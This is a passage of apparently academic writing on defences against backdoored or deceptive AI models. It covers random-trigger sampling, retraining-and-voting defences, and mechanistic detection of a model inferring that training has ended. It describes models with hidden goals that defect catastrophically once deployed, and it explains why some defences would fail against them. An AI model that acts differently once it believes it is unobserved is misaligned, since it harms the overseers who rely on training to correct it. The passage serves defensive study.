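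Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random-trigger assumption fits such goals badly. A sign that training has ended may have probability zero under the training distribution, so sampling triggers from that distribution would never produce one. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model acts catastrophically. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

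Learning-based defences also rely on the questionable assumption that a model trained afresh on clean outputs will behave well on the trigger input. This is plausible for an arbitrary exception, because different training runs would probably produce different exceptions and the vote would cancel them. But if the architecture and the data tend to produce the same hidden goal each time, most of the new models will defect on the same inputs, and the vote will select the defecting output.

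Mechanistic defences are more promising here because they don't rely on retraining. If a detector could recognise the computation a model uses to infer that training is over, it would work whether that computation came from an attacker or from ordinary training. Developers also have the training data and the full history of the weights, which the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender could expose the trigger with just one comparable piece of information, the original key.
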